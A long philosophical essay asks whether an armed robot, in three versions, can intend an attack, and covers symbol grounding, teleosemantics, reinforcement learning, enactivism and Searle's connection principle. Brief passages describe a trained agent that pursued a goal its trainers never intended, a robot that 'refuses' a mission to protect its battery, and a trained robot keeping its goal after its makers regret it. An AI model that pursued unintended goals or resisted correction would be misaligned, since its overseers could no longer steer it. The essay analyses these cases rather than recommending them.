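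### Does training on images and actions add anything?

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (final version, 2026) argues, contrary to the robot reply, that neither a body nor images are necessary or sufficient for inner states to be about the world. The paper argues that what matters is whether training selected the states for the information they carry.

Training on images may not be enough to give a system's inner states meaning. OpenAI trained its network CLIP to match pictures with captions, and success consisted only in finding the right pair, so Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that its states acquired the function of tracking anything beyond that task. Adding a robot body may not be enough either. In SayCan, a Google system from 2022, a language model broke an instruction into simple steps, and a robot with separate controls performed them. Nobody trained the language model further on whether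 the robot succeeded, so the robot's arm added nothing to the connection between the model's words and the world.

Systems like RT-2 and OpenVLA are different because their developers took a network that already handled images and language and trained it further to turn camera pictures and instructions into movements. States that carried information about an object's shape or position helped the network handle the object, so training preserved them. In a blog post looking back on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière regard such systems, including Google's Gemini Robotics, as the most interesting recent cases. At least some of their inner states persist because they help to choose actions that "make the world come out a certain way", a kind of success that text can only describe.

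The strength of this new connection depends on the training. Robot networks often learn by copying recorded movements. This training corrects the network when it departs from the recording, not when it drops the jacket. Success affects the training mainly because people chose recordings in which the task went well. Trial-and-error learning, with a reward for getting the jacket into the suitcase, ties the network's states to the outcome more directly. An armed robot that learned only from recordings of soldiers' movements would have a weaker claim to states about stopping trucks than one that practised on moving targets and kept the movements that worked.

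During the mission, a camera also connects the robot to a particular truck, which no amount of earlier training on text can do. Text may give a network states about trucks in general. The soldier on the ridge intends to stop the particular truck now coming round the bend, and she can single it out because she sees it. Likewise, if C's camera follows one truck and C adjusts its aim as that truck moves, the state that guides the gun depends on that truck and no other. Supporters of the robot reply were right that sensors add this connection, even if a body is not what first gives "truck" its meaning.

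### "Truck" in the three versions

Version A's stored pattern carries information about trucks, though not very reliably, and a match makes the gun fire. But its crew chose the pattern. Millière and Buckner note that designers' intentions might give some artificial systems their functions, and on that basis one can say that A makes a mistake when it fires at the dummy. Because the crew sets this standard of correctness, and nothing in A would be different if they had wanted to shoot dummies, A's states look more like words on paper than the other versions' states do.

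B does more with its TRUCK symbol than A does, using it to rank plans, choose a target and detect whether the road is already blocked. An error in the symbol therefore affects B's behaviour throughout. Whether the symbol has a function of its own depends on how B got its detector. If engineers wrote the detector by hand, its function came from them, as A's did. If the detector learned from thousands of pictures, training selected it for responding to trucks. People labelled those pictures, but parents also correct a child who calls a tractor a truck, and we don't conclude that the child's later thoughts about trucks belong to the parents.

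C's states have the best claim to being about trucks, because C has connections through text, images and movement. But C is also the hardest to interpret. Coelho Mollo and Millière warn that the contents of such networks may be partly or wholly alien, since training may have taught them to track features that match no human concept. C might have a state that tracks large warm objects moving along a pale strip of ground. In training, those objects would have been trucks on roads, but in the valley they might include an ambulance. Even if C did intend an attack, an officer who reported that it intended to attack trucks would then be wrong about its target.

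Millière and Buckner describe tests that could help, using grammar as their example. Engineers could adapt them to C as follows.

1. They train a probe to detect, from C's activations, whether there is a truck in view.
2. They remove the pattern that the probe found while a truck is approaching, and see whether C stops aiming at it.
3. They take a case in which C fired at the dummy and check whether the probe reads "truck". If it does, they shift the pattern towards "no truck", run the case again and see whether C holds its fire.

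If C does not fire in the last step, the engineers have good evidence that it fired earlier because it misrepresented the dummy as a truck. The test assumes that C's state was supposed to track trucks, which the engineers would have to support with facts about how they trained C.

### From a truck to an attack

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that grounded states are probably not enough for understanding, knowledge or agency. Cells in the visual cortex represent edges, for example, but nobody thinks the cells know about edges or intend to do anything with them. A robot with the same camera and detector as B could do nothing but count traffic.

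B also needs a state with the role of Anscombe's shopping list. Harnad's zebra example suggests how such a state could get its content. If B's symbols for trucks, the bend and being past something are all grounded, then its description of the required outcome, that no truck gets past the bend, is also about trucks and the bend. In C, a state could have the same role if training preserved it because it led to the outcome it represents.

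The argument from embodiment therefore removes one reason to deny that B or C could intend an attack, namely that their symbols are about trucks only in an engineer's mind. But it removes that reason only for someone who accepts a causal or historical theory of meaning, which Searle did not. It also doesn't show that B or C is committed to attacking. And even if every part of a goal is about the right things, the goal might be someone else's. The philosopher Patrick Butlin, whose work Millière and Buckner discuss, counts a system as an agent if it can learn to choose actions that help it achieve a goal over several steps. He thinks a system with desires must meet further conditions, including that it acquire a coherent set of goals through its own learning. Most systems built on language models don't acquire their goals this way, because their designers specify them, just as an officer gave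 B and C theirs.

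## Are a robot's purposes its own or its makers'?

Engineers built the example robot to obey orders, and an officer ordered it to stop the trucks. Someone could accept that the robot's inner states are about trucks and still hold that the attack is the officer's, carried out with an elaborate tool. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues the goals people specify and acts with some autonomy, while its objectives remain grounded in human design and use. If B and C are agentic tools, a person rather than the robot intends to attack the trucks.

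The objection contains two claims that need different answers. One is that the robot's goal comes from the officer, and the other is that whatever meaning the robot's states have comes from the people who built and use it.

### The soldier has orders too

The soldier didn't choose her goal either. An officer ordered her to stop the trucks, and she might not have attacked without the order, but she still intends to attack. The officer intends to cut off the garrison and is using her to do it, but his intention doesn't cancel hers. So a robot could have an intention even if its goal began as someone else's.

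She has also decided things that the officer never considered. He may not know that there is a northern ridge, so he can't have intended her to climb it in particular. The same is true of B and C, whereas A's crew picked A's ridge. This doesn't prove that B has an intention of its own, because the officer might intend B to stop the trucks from wherever its search leads. Similarly, a driver who follows a navigation app intends to reach the town by whatever route it finds, and few people would say that the app intends the route.

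A better reason for treating the soldier differently is that she accepted her order. She has other aims, such as staying alive and not killing prisoners, and she could have weighed the order against them and refused. B has nothing to weigh it against, because its program just adds the order to its list of goals. However, this difference seems to matter more for blame than for intention. A soldier so obedient that refusing never occurs to her still intends to attack. Even she understands the order in a way that doesn't depend on the officer, since "truck" would mean the same to her if he died. Critics deny that B has this kind of understanding.

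### Searle on computers and their users

In his Chinese Room argument, Searle assumed that a computer manipulates symbols and denied only that the symbols mean anything to it. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), he made the more radical argument that a computer has no symbols independently of the people who use it.

1. The standard definition of computation refers to symbols, such as 0s and 1s, and to rules for changing them.
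2. Nothing in physics makes something a symbol. Engineers may count 4 volts as a 1 and 7 volts as a 0, but they could have chosen other voltages, or built an equivalent device out of cats, mice and cheese.
3. So a physical process is a computation only relative to someone who treats its states as symbols.

Searle compared computers to chairs. A natural object shaped like a chair functions as one only for someone who uses or regards it that way. This raises no difficulty for an ordinary computer, because its user supplies the interpretation. But on this view, B's search for a route would be only a description that engineers apply to changes of voltage. If there was no search without the engineers, B could hardly have settled on the northern ridge by itself.

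Searle gave the example of the wall behind him, which he said was running the word processor WordStar because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matches the program's structure. He conceded that a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, for instance by requiring the right causal relations between states. But he thought the main problem would remain, because someone would still have to treat those states as symbols.

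B's causal relations support the claim that its goal is its own more than Searle allowed. Deleting the stored goal stops B from firing, and the goal would still make that difference if no living engineer could read the code. Searle also accepted that people define carburettors and thermostats by their physical effects. A defender of B can define its goal in the same way, without mentioning 0s and 1s, as a state that keeps the motors running towards the ridge, redirects them at the rockfall, and stops having these effects once no truck can pass. Searle could accept this physical description and still ask what makes the state a goal and not just a cause, but that question is about where purposes come from, in people as well as in machines, rather than about computation.

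### A coin detector in Panama

Dennett thought that Searle had the wrong picture of human purposes. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988), he started with the coin detector in a soft-drink machine that accepts American quarters. When someone inserts a quarter, the detector enters a state he called Q, which means roughly "this is a quarter". Sometimes a worthless metal slug also puts it in Q. That counts as a mistake only because the people who build and own the machine want quarters. Nothing in the mechanism makes it a fallible detector of quarters rather than a perfect detector of quarters-or-slugs.

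Suppose somebody ships the vending machine to Panama without changing its mechanism. It can't distinguish American quarters from Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984, because American mints struck both from the same stock. If the local Pepsi franchise chose it because it detects quarter-balboas, the state it enters when it accepts a coin means "quarter-balboa" from the first coin, and an American quarter counts as a slug. If the machine arrived by accident, that state means nothing until someone puts the machine to use.

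Version A could change sides in this way. Suppose enemy forces capture it and both armies drive the same model of truck. Before the capture, A made a mistake whenever it fired at one of its original army's trucks. Afterwards, firing at those trucks is its purpose, even though nobody has changed its wiring.

Most philosophers accept such conclusions about simple machines, but many of them, including Searle, Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, denied that the same could be true of a person. Dennett imagined a man called Jones who travels to another planet and looks at a "schmorse", an animal that only trained biologists can tell from a horse. Believers in original intentionality think there must be a fact about whether Jones wrongly takes it for a horse or has formed a new and correct belief about a schmorse. Dennett thought there need be no such fact, just as there is none for a coin detector on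 its first day in Panama.

### The robot that guards a sleeper

To make this easier to believe, Dennett asked his readers to imagine wanting to see the twenty-fifth century. The traveller must lie in a refrigerated capsule until 2401, and something has to power and protect the capsule. A fixed installation can't move if someone builds a freeway through it, so the traveller builds a giant robot to carry the capsule. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger, and compete or form alliances with other people's robots. Because the traveller will be unconscious, the robot must make its own plans. Some may take a century, and some may go badly wrong. Another robot might even persuade it to give up its mission.

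The argument then has four steps.

1. Anyone who agrees with Searle about machines must say that the robot has only derived intentionality, however clever it is, because someone built it to serve an end that was not its own.
2. The biologist Richard Dawkins described living things, people included, as survival machines that natural selection has shaped to preserve their genes.
3. So people also exist to serve an end that is not their own.
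4. If that makes the robot's intentionality derived, it makes human intentionality derived too.

Dennett accepted this conclusion. He still called human intentionality real, but he thought a shopping list in someone's head is no more intrinsically about anything than one on paper. If he is right, the soldier's plan and B's plan do not differ in the way the objection requires.

The drawback is the same as with Ella's two interpreters, since Dennett thought no further fact could decide between readings that fit equally well. In his example, a tribe uses the word "glug" for the explosive gas in its marshes, which is methane, the only such gas the tribe has encountered. If a visitor shows them acetylene and they call it glug, nothing in their past use determines whether they have made a mistake. That seems easier to accept for the word "glug" than for a soldier's intention to shoot at one side's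 trucks.

### Where the comparison may fail

Dennett himself raised the difficulty that an engineer has purposes and can give them to a robot, whereas genes have none and natural selection has no foresight. He answered that selection can favour a design for one reason rather than another without representing any reason. For example, it favoured hearts because they circulate blood, not because they beat rhythmically. He concluded that if anything has original intentionality, natural selection does.

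His opponents can accept this account of evolution and draw the opposite conclusion. Derived intentionality is aboutness that comes from someone else's mind, and natural selection has no mind, so people's purposes are not derived in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes theories that take this approach and try to explain how original intentionality arises from natural processes that are not themselves about anything.

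This is the best reply to Dennett, but it makes having intentions depend heavily on ancestry. Suppose biologists discovered that aliens had designed the first human beings to mine a metal and had then lost interest. It is hard to believe that the soldier would therefore not intend to attack. If she still would, then having makers can't by itself prevent B from having intentions.

Independence from the maker looks more important. People pursue many ends that do nothing for their genes, and Dennett's robot can desert the sleeper it was built to protect. B has no such independence. If it began to guard the trucks, its engineers would look for a bug and probably find one. C is different, because training can leave a network with a goal that nobody wanted. In the video game that Ward and colleagues discuss, the program had learned to run to the far right of the level, although its trainers wanted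 it to get the coin. If running right was its goal, it can't have taken that goal from its trainers, who never had it. A disobedient robot would therefore more clearly have its own purposes than an obedient one.

### Purposes that come from history

A theory that ties purpose to history has to specify which histories give a thing a purpose. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of a thing *X* is to do *Z* if *Z* results from *X*'s being there and *X* is there because it results in *Z*. This definition is too broad. If gas leaking from a hose overcomes everyone who comes to repair it, the leak persists because it poisons people, so the definition wrongly counts poisoning people as the leak's function.

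Function in Ruth Millikan's sense requires a history of copying, like the one that links today's hearts to earlier hearts that pumped. Because function depends on this history and not merely on present abilities, a diseased pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it can't secrete any.

Her theory also covers purposes that a thing gets from a person's intentions. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* explains that a screwdriver gets the function of driving a particular screw into a particular piece of wood from the intention of the person holding it. A goal that engineers type into B seems to get its function in much the same way.

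Besides a function, Dretske required an inner state that controls behaviour because of what the state means, and he thought that only learning could give a state this role. Suppose a bird pecks at random and finds that red pellets taste good. Some state of its visual system occurs when red pellets are in view. The bird learns to peck when it is in that state, partly because the state goes with red pellets. From then on, the state causes pecking because of what it indicates. Dretske told Dennett that people could in principle make an artefact that acquired original intentionality, but not one that had it from the moment of its creation.

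B fails this test even if its detector learned from thousands of pictures to connect trucks to the symbol TRUCK, because the engineers connected that symbol to the gun.

Fodor objected that Dretske needs a sharp line between the period when a state is acquiring its meaning and the later period when it can be mistaken, and that nothing marks where the first period ends. Dennett added that if trial and error within one life can give a state its meaning, so should trial and error over many generations. His example was a newly hatched cuckoo, which tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest. It has learned nothing, but its movements clearly have a purpose. The example may help Dretske more than Dennett allowed, since few people would say that the chick intends to kill its rivals. Like the chick, A does something for a reason it does not understand.

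### Does reward give a robot goals?

Patrick Butlin thinks that learning is necessary for having goals but that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. His example in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) is AlexNet, a 2012 network that learned to sort images into 1,000 categories. It learned to produce the label "panda" when in a state that correlates with pictures of pandas, and it learned this because of that correlation. So it meets Dretske's conditions, although it isn't pursuing anything.

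AlexNet was trained by supervised learning, in which the trainers supply the correct output for each input and the network's outputs do not affect what it receives next. In reinforcement learning, the system receives a numerical reward after each action, and that action helps produce the situation it faces next. To do well, the system must learn to reach situations from which it can get more reward.

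One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action it corrects the estimate in the direction of this error:

error = *R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation, *a*′ is the best action available there, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less.

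Suppose engineers train a robot in a simulated valley. Firing from the road earns 1 point. Climbing the ridge earns nothing, but firing from the ridge earns 10 points and ends the run. The robot's estimates all start at 0, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and each correction moves an estimate by half the error.

| Run | Action | Error | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Climb | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
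| 1 | Fire from the ridge | 10 + 0 − 0 = 10 | 5 |
| 2 | Climb | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 2.25 |
| 2 | Fire from the ridge | 10 + 0 − 5 = 5 | 7.5 |

After two runs, the robot rates climbing at 2.25, which is more than it can get by firing from the road. It now climbs because climbing led to something else that earned points, though climbing itself has never earned any.

Butlin defines an agent as a system that produces some of its outputs selectively, in response to its inputs, through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. A process is sensitive to instrumental value if it uses information about how outputs change later inputs and works to increase reward over a whole episode. On his account, having goals and being an agent go together.

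B has most of the marks of intention but does surprisingly badly by this standard. Butlin denies that a program is an agent if it plans with a model supplied by its programmers, because it has learned nothing. B would qualify if it had learned for itself what its actions lead to and which situations bring reward, and had then searched ahead. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that such systems are capable of something one may reasonably call action for reasons.

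Whether C has goals in Butlin's sense depends on its training. It does if it practised in a simulated valley and reward shaped what it did there, and it keeps those goals after the engineers stop the training. Learning to predict text is not enough, because during that training the network's outputs don't affect its later inputs. Copying recordings of soldiers is not enough either, even if C ends up behaving exactly like a robot that learned by reward.

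The robot's purpose came from the engineers, who chose its reward. Evolution likewise had a large part in determining what people find rewarding, and parents and sergeants add to it. A more useful test of whose purpose it is would be what happens when the makers change their minds. A pin on a general's map stands for something else as soon as he decides that it does. The trained robot would go on climbing the ridge and firing even if everyone who had trained it came to regret it. An enemy who captured the robot would have to retrain it to give it a new goal, whereas the Panamanian franchise gave the coin detector a new one just by finding a new use for it.

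C also takes orders. If its training rewarded it for carrying out whatever order it received, its own goal might be obedience, with the attack as a means. C would then be rather like the soldier who hates the driver but fires only because she was ordered to.

The essay *think carefully before calling rl policies agents* warns that reinforcement learning researchers call their trained systems "agents" by convention, and so assume what they need to show. Butlin argues for the label, but he doesn't intend his account of goals to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. A history of reward could therefore give C a purpose of its own without giving it everything the soldier has when she intends to attack.

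### The soldier from the swamp

C's chance duplicate has a human counterpart that is a problem for all these theories. In a thought experiment Donald Davidson described in 1987, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact physical copy of him. Suppose it copies the soldier instead. At dusk the copy climbs the northern ridge and shoots the driver of the first truck to come round the bend. Asked why, she says she has orders. But she has never learned anything and natural selection did not produce her, so if purposes require a history of selection or learning, she did not intend to kill him.

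Many people find this absurd. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* expresses their reaction by borrowing Shylock's speech from *The Merchant of Venice*, asking if the creature doesn't have eyes, hands, senses and passions like anyone else. Butlin accepts the strange conclusion and holds that the copy would not at first be an agent. Defenders of such theories can add that they are describing what mental states really are, as chemists describe what water really is, and that people can recognise either in everyday life without being experts on what it is.

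That defence would be stronger if history explained something about the copy's conduct that her present state does not. History explains how a soldier normally comes to be organised as she is, but the copy is organised that way without it. The case therefore counts against making history a strict requirement. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes defining agency as the ability to model the results of one's possible actions. The copy could meet that definition, and B would have a good claim to meet it too.

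An army could easily train one robot by reward and load its finished network into a hundred others. On Millikan's theory, the copies' internal states plausibly have the same functions as the original's, because engineers copied those states for what they did in the original. On a strict reading of Dretske's theory, only the robot that did the learning has purposes of its own. It would be odd if that robot could intend an attack but the copies running the same network could not.

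### Sampling and choosing

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that no amount of sophistication gives current language models purposes of their own. His main conclusion is that they can't be morally responsible, because responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments. Such an agent's states must have meaning for the agent itself, which he calls intrinsic intentionality, and it must be able to take its actions as its own. Keshet thinks that transformer models, which include most language models, meet neither condition. He applies the argument to systems that also process images and to models that reason step by step, so it would probably cover C.

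Keshet bases this on how the models work. A model trained on prediction learns which words tend to follow which, not what is true, and then usually picks its words partly at random. The same question can therefore get different answers, but he holds that the model neither weighs alternatives nor commits to the result. It may produce a claim that people ought to keep their promises in one conversation and a justification for breaking them in another, without treating either as binding.

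He is right that a random pick is not by itself a choice, but randomness doesn't rule out intention. If the soldier tosses a coin between two equally good ridges and then plans her evening around the northern one, she intends to climb it. On Bratman's account, intention depends on what happens after the coin lands. C may likewise pick the words "northern ridge" partly at random, and what matters is whether it then sticks to them.

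Butlin's work best answers the rest of the argument. Keshet describes training as prediction alone and states that models sample outputs only after training ends. But a model trained by reward also samples outputs during training, and changes according to the rewards they earn. Butlin's example is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained this way to give answers that people judged to be good. Butlin agrees that a model that has only learned to predict text is not an agent, but his reason is how the model was trained, so it doesn't apply to every model with the same design.

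Keshet's reply to functionalists, who identify mental states by their functional roles, has a similar gap. He objects that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. Most functionalists would agree, since they also care about the processes between input and output. Keshet also claims that models can't take their outputs as their own, but this claim is weakened by an experiment in which Claude disowned the word "bread" in its output unless researchers had planted the matching pattern beforehand.

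Keshet's demand that meaning exist for the system itself is harder to answer. His example is a thermometer that shows 22°C. If the reading is wrong, the device has malfunctioned, but it has not made a mistake, because it neither experiences nor understands temperature. C's history of reward gives its states a standard of success that doesn't depend on anyone's current interpretation, which the thermometer lacks. But this history does not show that success or failure means anything to C. If such meaning requires experience, a robot could have purposes of its own and still not meet Keshet's demand.

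## Does intending require a living body or a conscious mind?

Keshet wants a system's states to mean something to the system itself. The soldier is alive, so a shell or a cold night can harm her, and she is conscious, so she can feel the cold and think about what she is going to do. These traits might give her states that meaning, and a robot may lack them. If intending requires either life or consciousness, version B could plan perfectly and still not intend to attack.

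### The argument from life

Enactivism is the view that a living creature perceives and thinks by interacting with its surroundings, rather than by processing an inner picture of them. The name comes from *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, but the view draws partly on biology from the 1970s. In that decade Varela and Humberto Maturana, both Chilean biologists, introduced the term autopoiesis, or self-production, for what they thought distinguished living things from machines. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that keeps producing the components that carry out those processes. A cell makes its own membrane, which holds together the chemicals that make it, whereas a truck factory makes trucks rather than itself.

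In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) explain how goals are supposed to arise from self-production.

1. A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself or it will fall apart.
2. Some of what it meets therefore helps it to continue, and some threatens it.
3. This gives it a standard of success and failure that comes from its own organisation, not from an observer.
4. It perceives and acts in the light of that standard, so things matter to it.

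Because a robot does not rebuild itself, enactivists conclude that nothing on the valley road is good or bad for B, and that B succeeds only by its engineers' standards.

Banafsheh Rafiee and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, want AI researchers to adopt enactive ideas. They ask whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour and whether the standard it uses is its own. A network that learns from labelled pictures fails both tests, and they think language models do too. That judgement seems too harsh on version C, which could notice that its route was blocked and change its plan. Rafiee and Sutton think reinforcement learning comes closer to the enactive picture but lacks important elements. A robot trained by reward learns to estimate how well it is doing, but its engineers decided what counts as doing well.

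### Five ways to have a body

Supporters of the robot reply to Searle proposed giving the computer a camera and limbs. Enactivists consider this the wrong kind of body. Ziemke's early-2000s paper *Are Robots Embodied?* distinguishes five ways researchers use the word "embodied".

| Kind of embodiment | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Structural coupling | The system and its surroundings can affect each other | A granite outcrop that the wind wears down and that diverts the wind |
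| Historical | Past interaction with its surroundings has shaped the system | An animal adapted to its habitat |
| Physical | A material body, and on a stricter version sensors and motors | B on its tracks |
| Organismoid | A body that resembles a living one in some relevant way | A wheeled robot with microphones as far apart as a cricket's ears |
| Organismic | A living body | The soldier |

All three versions of the armed robot are physically embodied, and C is also historically embodied if it practised with its own body. Giving C arms, legs and a head would make its body organismoid but bring it no closer to being alive.

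Ziemke acknowledged that robots can learn, and that other researchers had even used simulated evolution to design robot bodies. But a person started that process, judged the results and had the winning design built from parts, after which the body stopped developing. An animal, by contrast, grows from a single cell that is already a working whole. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll had drawn this contrast in 1928, saying that machines act according to plans, whereas organisms are acting plans. Ziemke concluded that a robot's success or failure depends entirely on how a designer or observer evaluates it, and that Searle's argument therefore still applied to robots.

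"Entirely" is too strong for a robot trained by reward, because it can keep its goal even after its trainers come to regret that goal. Ziemke is more convincing about the robot's needs, since any needs it has came from its makers.

### A robot that guards its battery

Engineers can give a robot needs of a sort. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, proposes machines modelled on interoception, which is the sensing of conditions inside one's own body, such as hunger or a racing heart. The machine keeps track of internal variables like charge, heat and strain, each with a preferred range, and loses reward when one of them leaves its range:

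*c* = Σ ρᵢ Φ(*v*ᵢ)

*r* = *r*(task) − λ*c*

Here *v*ᵢ is one internal variable, Φ measures how far it is outside its range, and ρᵢ is its importance. Adding these up gives the internal cost *c*. λ determines how much that cost counts relative to success at the task.

Suppose B should keep its battery above 30% and its motors below 80 °C, with an internal penalty of 2 for each missing percentage point of charge and 1 for each extra degree. A steep track gets B to the ridge in time for the first truck. Arriving in time is worth 100, but the climb leaves the battery at 10% and the motors at 90 °C, for a penalty of 2 × 20 + 10 = 50. A longer route misses the first truck and is worth 70, but it leaves the battery at 25% and the motors cool, for a penalty of 2 × 5 = 10.

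| λ | Steep track | Longer route | Staying parked | What B does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 | 0 | Takes the steep track |
| 1 | 50 | 60 | 0 | Takes the longer route |
| 10 | −400 | −30 | 0 | Stays parked |

When λ is 10, B "refuses" the mission in order to protect itself. Candia-Rivera suggests that a formula like this may keep success at the task from making up for serious internal damage. Subtraction alone can't guarantee that, because B will still ruin its motors if λ is small enough or the trucks are valuable enough.

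Candia-Rivera doesn't think B now has anything at stake. He writes that such machines lack genuine concern, and he uses words like "meaning" only to describe how they function. Similarly, Ziemke (2023), in *Understanding Social Robots*, allows that a robot lawn mower that finds its charging station might have some form of artificial intentionality, but holds that this is fundamentally different from the natural kind.

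The obvious difference is that a starving soldier's body breaks down its own muscle and eventually dies, while B keeps its map and goal in storage when its battery runs flat and can be recharged months later. Engineers could remove that difference by storing B's program in memory that loses its contents without power. B would then lose everything that makes it B if its battery ran flat. But it is hard to believe that changing a memory chip could give a machine the ability to intend an attack. Enactivists could correctly reply that this B would still not be producing its own parts, but the example does suggest that being easy to destroy is not what gives a creature goals.

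### Robots driven by living neurons

If the objection to robots is that they aren't made of living tissue, one could try building them partly from it. A University of Reading team that included Slawomir Nasuto did this with cortical tissue from rat foetuses. They separated the cells and grew tens of thousands of neurons on a plate with an eight-by-eight grid of electrodes. Within a day the neurons had formed a dense network. The team then connected the culture to a small wheeled robot, whose ultrasonic sensors sent signals that stimulated the neurons, and the neurons' activity steered the wheels. The robot could avoid obstacles, but it learned nothing as complicated as B's route to the ridge. Another group trained a similar culture to steer in a chosen direction.

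Nasuto and Bishop, in *Of (zombie) mice and animats*, deny that a robot controlled by cultured neurons understands or intends anything. Laboratory equipment keeps the neurons alive whatever the robot does, so avoiding a wall does not benefit them. The training also imposes patterns unrelated to the cells' needs.

Nasuto and Bishop's next example is a mouse with a complete living body. In one experiment, researchers made neurons in a mouse's right motor cortex sensitive to light. The mouse kept turning left while the light was on and went back to exploring when they switched it off. Nasuto and Bishop imagine extending this control until the mouse presses levers that spell out correct answers in Chinese. It would be a "zombie mouse", with a healthy body and brain but no understanding of the answers and no ownership of its movements.

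Nasuto and Bishop are surely right about the mouse, and the case shows that living tissue is not enough. However, the case can be explained without mentioning metabolism. The light bypasses whatever the mouse was trying to do, much as someone might grab the soldier's hand and squeeze her finger against the trigger. In B, by contrast, the stored goal produces the movement. Nasuto and Bishop also describe rats that other researchers steered by stimulating the whisker areas of their brains and rewarding correct turns through an electrode. The rats would climb on command but refused tasks that seemed dangerous. Like a soldier under orders, they were acting on their own wants, although somebody else had chosen the destination.

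Nasuto and Bishop also argue from the man in the Chinese room. His rule-book lets him answer questions about trucks, but it can't help him if someone asks in Chinese, "Are you hungry?" He would starve with the right symbols in front of him. But the question was addressed to the system he works in, and the hunger is his own. If someone asked B about its energy, it could answer "12%" from its charge sensor, which would describe B's own condition. Nasuto and Bishop reply that extra sensors only make the rule-book longer. This returns to the original dispute about whether symbols linked to the world can have meaning, so the question about hunger adds little.

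### Where goals come from and what they are

Enactivists plausibly explain how goals first appeared on Earth, but functionalists can accept that whole explanation and still deny that it describes what a goal is. Natural selection explains why animals have hearts, but an implanted mechanical device can also pump blood. Similarly, metabolism might explain why animals came to have goals without being part of what a goal is.

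The soldier's case supports this. She may intend an attack that she expects to kill her, so her intention need not serve her survival. An enactivist can answer that only a creature with needs could have come to care about anything else, including a war. That may be true of every creature so far, but it would still be a claim about how the capacity arises rather than what it is.

Critics argue instead that simulating intention is not intending, just as a computer simulation of digestion doesn't digest anything. But digestion changes food, which the simulation never touches. An intention settles what to do and guides movement, and B's plan guides a real vehicle up a real hill, so B is not merely simulating guidance. If intending also includes caring whether one succeeds, though, B may be simulating that part.

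The biologist Daniel McShea takes a position between the two camps in *Machine wanting* (2013). He argues that wants are physical things, so no machine that works by pure logic will ever want anything. In his view, every goal-directed system has a nested structure, in which a small thing moves around inside a larger field that directs it. For example, a bacterium in a sugar gradient can stray and then return because the gradient still directs it. Nothing in this structure has to be alive, and McShea allows that the field could in principle be virtual, so that an ordinary computer might simulate behaviour driven by wants. He suspects, though, that physical fields work better and may need new hardware.

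Being alive also does little to explain why some living things intend and others don't. Bacteria and oak trees produce themselves just as the soldier does, yet few people would say that an oak intends anything. Unlike the oak, the soldier can settle on a plan, work out the steps and keep to it. Life could still be a background condition that all intending creatures share, but the enactivist argument as it stands does not show that it is more than that.

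### Searle's connection principle

The claim that intending requires consciousness is harder to dismiss. Under Searle's connection principle, a state has original intentionality only if it is conscious or is the kind of thing that could become conscious. A shortened version of his argument follows.

1. A mental state represents its object under some aspects and not others. The soldier wants to stop the first truck. It happens to be the truck with new tyres, but she doesn't want to stop it as the truck with new tyres.
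2. Facts about nerve cells and behaviour are not enough to determine which aspect a state has.
3. While a mental state is unconscious, nothing exists except facts about nerve cells.
4. Unconscious states nevertheless have aspects. The soldier still intends to stop the first truck when she is asleep.
5. They must therefore get their aspects from the conscious thoughts they could become.

The principle allows that the soldier intends the attack even during a dreamless sleep, because she could wake up and think about it. But it rules out B intending it if nothing in B could ever be conscious.

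A defender of B will dispute the second step. If engineers put the new tyres on a different truck and B still fires at the first one, they have learned which aspect matters to B. Searle could answer with aspects that always occur together, such as being water and being H₂O. A person can want water without having heard of hydrogen, but no test like the tyre swap could show which aspect the person has in mind. Facts about how a system reasons might show this, since someone who thinks of water as H₂O can infer that it contains hydrogen. Searle would say that even those facts are not enough.

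The philosopher Uriah Kriegel distinguishes two claims in Searle's text. The weaker claim is that a creature with intentional states must be able to have some conscious state. The stronger claim is that each unconscious intentional state must itself be potentially conscious.

Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, argue against the stronger claim. They consider someone with a word on the tip of her tongue. Her guesses tend to have the right first letter and the right number of syllables, so something in her represents the word. When the word comes to her, that representation has very different effects. A mental state's effects help determine what kind of state it is, so the conscious state may be a new state rather than the old one made conscious. Likewise, a whisper and a shout can have the same content, though a particular whisper could perhaps never have been a shout.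 So some unconscious states may have content even though those states could never have been conscious.

Fodor and Lepore admit that this is a technical objection. They also complain that Searle's only argument for consciousness is that he can think of nothing else to distinguish real intentionality from fake, and that he gives no reason why consciousness should be what distinguishes them. But they find it plausible that a creature that could never be conscious would have no intentional states. The unconscious states that psychologists study are not a counterexample, because they belong to people, who are conscious for much of the day. Fodor and Lepore's objections therefore don't refute this weaker claim, which is all an opponent of B needs.

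### Harnad on doing and feeling

Harnad, who proposed grounding symbols in the senses, never thought grounding was enough for a mind. In the National Humanities Center's *Doing, Feeling, Meaning and Explaining* (2011), he considers a robot that can do everything we can, indistinguishably from us. Scientists who understood exactly how it works could explain everything it does, whether or not it feels anything. If it does feel, they still couldn't explain how or why.

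In a comment on the essay, Harnad (2011) wrote that he thinks such a robot would feel, but that nobody could know, though people sometimes take him to mean that it would feel nothing. He added that if it felt nothing, it could not be afraid and could only act as if it were. In his replies to critics at Consciousness Online, he treats having feelings as the same thing as having a mind, so a robot without feelings would have no mind, however well it talked.

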